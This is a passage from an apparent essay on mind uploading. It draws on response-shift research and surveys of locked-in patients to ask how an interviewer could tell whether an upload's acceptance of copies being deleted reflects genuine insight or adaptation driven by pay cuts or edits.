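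No one has observed an upload's values changing, but researchers have studied a similar problem, called response shift, in patients. A patient's answer to the same question can mean something different after they fall ill. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped them. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge themselves by a different standard.

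Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz later distinguished three kinds of change, each of which could explain why Mara has stopped complaining:

- Changed standards: a fire destroys a neighbour and all his backups, and Mara now keeps the word "terrible" for events like that. She still thinks a copy's ending is bad.
- Changed priorities: she thinks it as bad as ever, but cares more about her afternoons with her daughter.
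- Changed meaning: she no longer counts it as a death.

Only a changed meaning could be a reinterpretation of what death is. If an uploaded person's standards or priorities change, she still has the old value but measures it differently or gives it less weight. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes a change in meaning among some psychiatric patients, who had never thought of bodily symptoms as part of depression before treatment but did afterwards. That looks more like learning what depression is than replacing one idea with another. These kinds of change aren't always easy to separate. *Response shifting*, which brings together 14 studies that used qualitative methods, found that changed priorities and changed meanings commonly occurred together.

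Researchers use the "then-test" to detect changed standards. Patients rate themselves before treatment and again afterwards, and at the second session they also rate how they were before treatment. Suppose Mara says in her first month that a copy's ending troubles her 9 out of 10, and two years later says 2. When the interviewer then asks how much it troubled her in the first month, she says 4. Her rating has fallen by 7 points, but by her present standard the fall is only 2 points, from 4 to 2. The method attributes the other 5 points, the difference between her original 9 and her retrospective 4, to a changed standard.

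Critics reply that she may have forgotten how upset she was. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list other explanations, including a wish to give acceptable answers and people's assumptions about how much they must have changed. The method also assumes that most people in a group shift in the same direction. Sébille and colleagues examined 11 methods and concluded that none was best. They add that patients who report less acute pain but the same pain overall may have adapted, or may simply have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. In Mara's case, the equivalent would be an engineer secretly turning down her alarm.

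Uploads could avoid relying on memory. An operator could start a backup from Mara's first month, which would remember the phone call as if it had happened yesterday. Both Maras could then rate the same descriptions of copies ending. But the operator would have to either keep the restarted Mara running or end her, and that first month is when Mara most minded copies ending.

### The locked-in survey

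People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, most often because of a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of these, 91 replied (54%), but 26 left out answers about their quality of life. The other 65 rated their well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome). The researchers counted the 47 people (72%) who chose 0 or higher as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the remaining 18.

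The patients who didn't reply may have been the unhappiest. If everyone outside the 65 was unhappy, only 28% of those invited were happy. Most patients also needed a helper to give their answers, which may have discouraged complaints.

Patients who had lived with the syndrome for longer tended to be happier. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients had reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of their earlier needs and values. They add that unhappy patients may have died sooner, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody adapted. Copying can similarly change a city's opinions without persuading anyone. A later study by Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed the same people over time. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*,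 nearly 75% of the 39 patients who answered in both 2007 and 2013 reported a stable or improved quality of life. But 28 of the 67 who answered in 2007 didn't answer again.

People disagree about whether such reports show adjustment, meaning that patients are content because they now expect less, like Elster's fox, or insight into their lives that healthy people lack. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen leaned towards insight in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study published in BMJ Open* (2011), where he said that outsiders shouldn't presume to know what it is like to be in that condition. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, also note that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume. Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that people who call disabled people's preferences adaptive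 often assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute.

The survey's scale offers some support for insight. Patients compared the present with the best time in their own lives, so they couldn't score well just by comparing themselves with people worse off. Some people with paralysed legs remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, and if locked-in patients do the same, their present ratings are too low. But someone who has learned to want less could still give an honest +3, so the scale can't rule out adjustment.

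Another of the survey's results is hard to explain on either reading. 58% of patients said they didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and only about half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation. Yet only four of the 59 who answered the question about euthanasia (7%) said they wanted it. Someone can evidently be content with her life and not want doctors to prolong it, so an interviewer can't tell what a person values just by asking whether she is happy.

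The patients were also describing their own lives. When Mara says it is fine to end a copy, she is speaking about someone else's life. That makes her more like the relatives, who often guess wrong. The copy is in the patient's position, so its answer matters more than hers.

### Before and after the scan

An interviewer who doesn't work for the company that will run Mara could question her before the scan and keep a recording. Paul's argument is a reason to question her again in her first week as an upload, when she will know more than her original did but will have had little time to adapt. The interviewer would return after a month, a year and two years, each time showing her the earlier answers only after she had given new ones.

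| Record before the scan | Ask afterwards | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How bad several described endings would be, and why | How bad are they now, and why? | Her ratings have fallen, but she can't say why |
| Which causes of a change of mind she would trust | What changed your mind, and when? | It changed just after a pay cut or an edit to her model |
| What she fears about her own death | Would you change places with the copy at four o'clock? | She finds the ending acceptable only for the copy |
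| What she would pay to keep a copy running | If money were no object, would you keep them all? | Yes |
| What should stay forbidden even if her upload disagrees | Should that still stand? | She wants someone to destroy the recording |
| How strongly she reacts to other losses | How do you react to them now? | Nothing upsets her any more |

Researchers who study response shift ask patients whether a "good day" means something different to them now. Mara's interviewer could ask her the same about "dying". If Mara says the word means what it always did, the interviewer can compare her answer with the recording.

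The interviewer should question some of the copies too, shortly before five. A copy that could save itself by objecting might exaggerate, and one worried about Mara's job might keep quiet. The operator could draw lots beforehand to decide which copies will carry on, and promise that no answer will change the result.

One warning sign proves little. Mara might insist that she has always felt this way simply because she has forgotten her old opinion, as people do. But if she stopped minding the deletions in the week of a pay cut, and would keep every copy if she could afford to, we would have good reason to doubt her calm. The operator could then store each day's copy instead of deleting it, so that it could be restarted if Mara turned out to be wrong that nobody dies when a copy is deleted.
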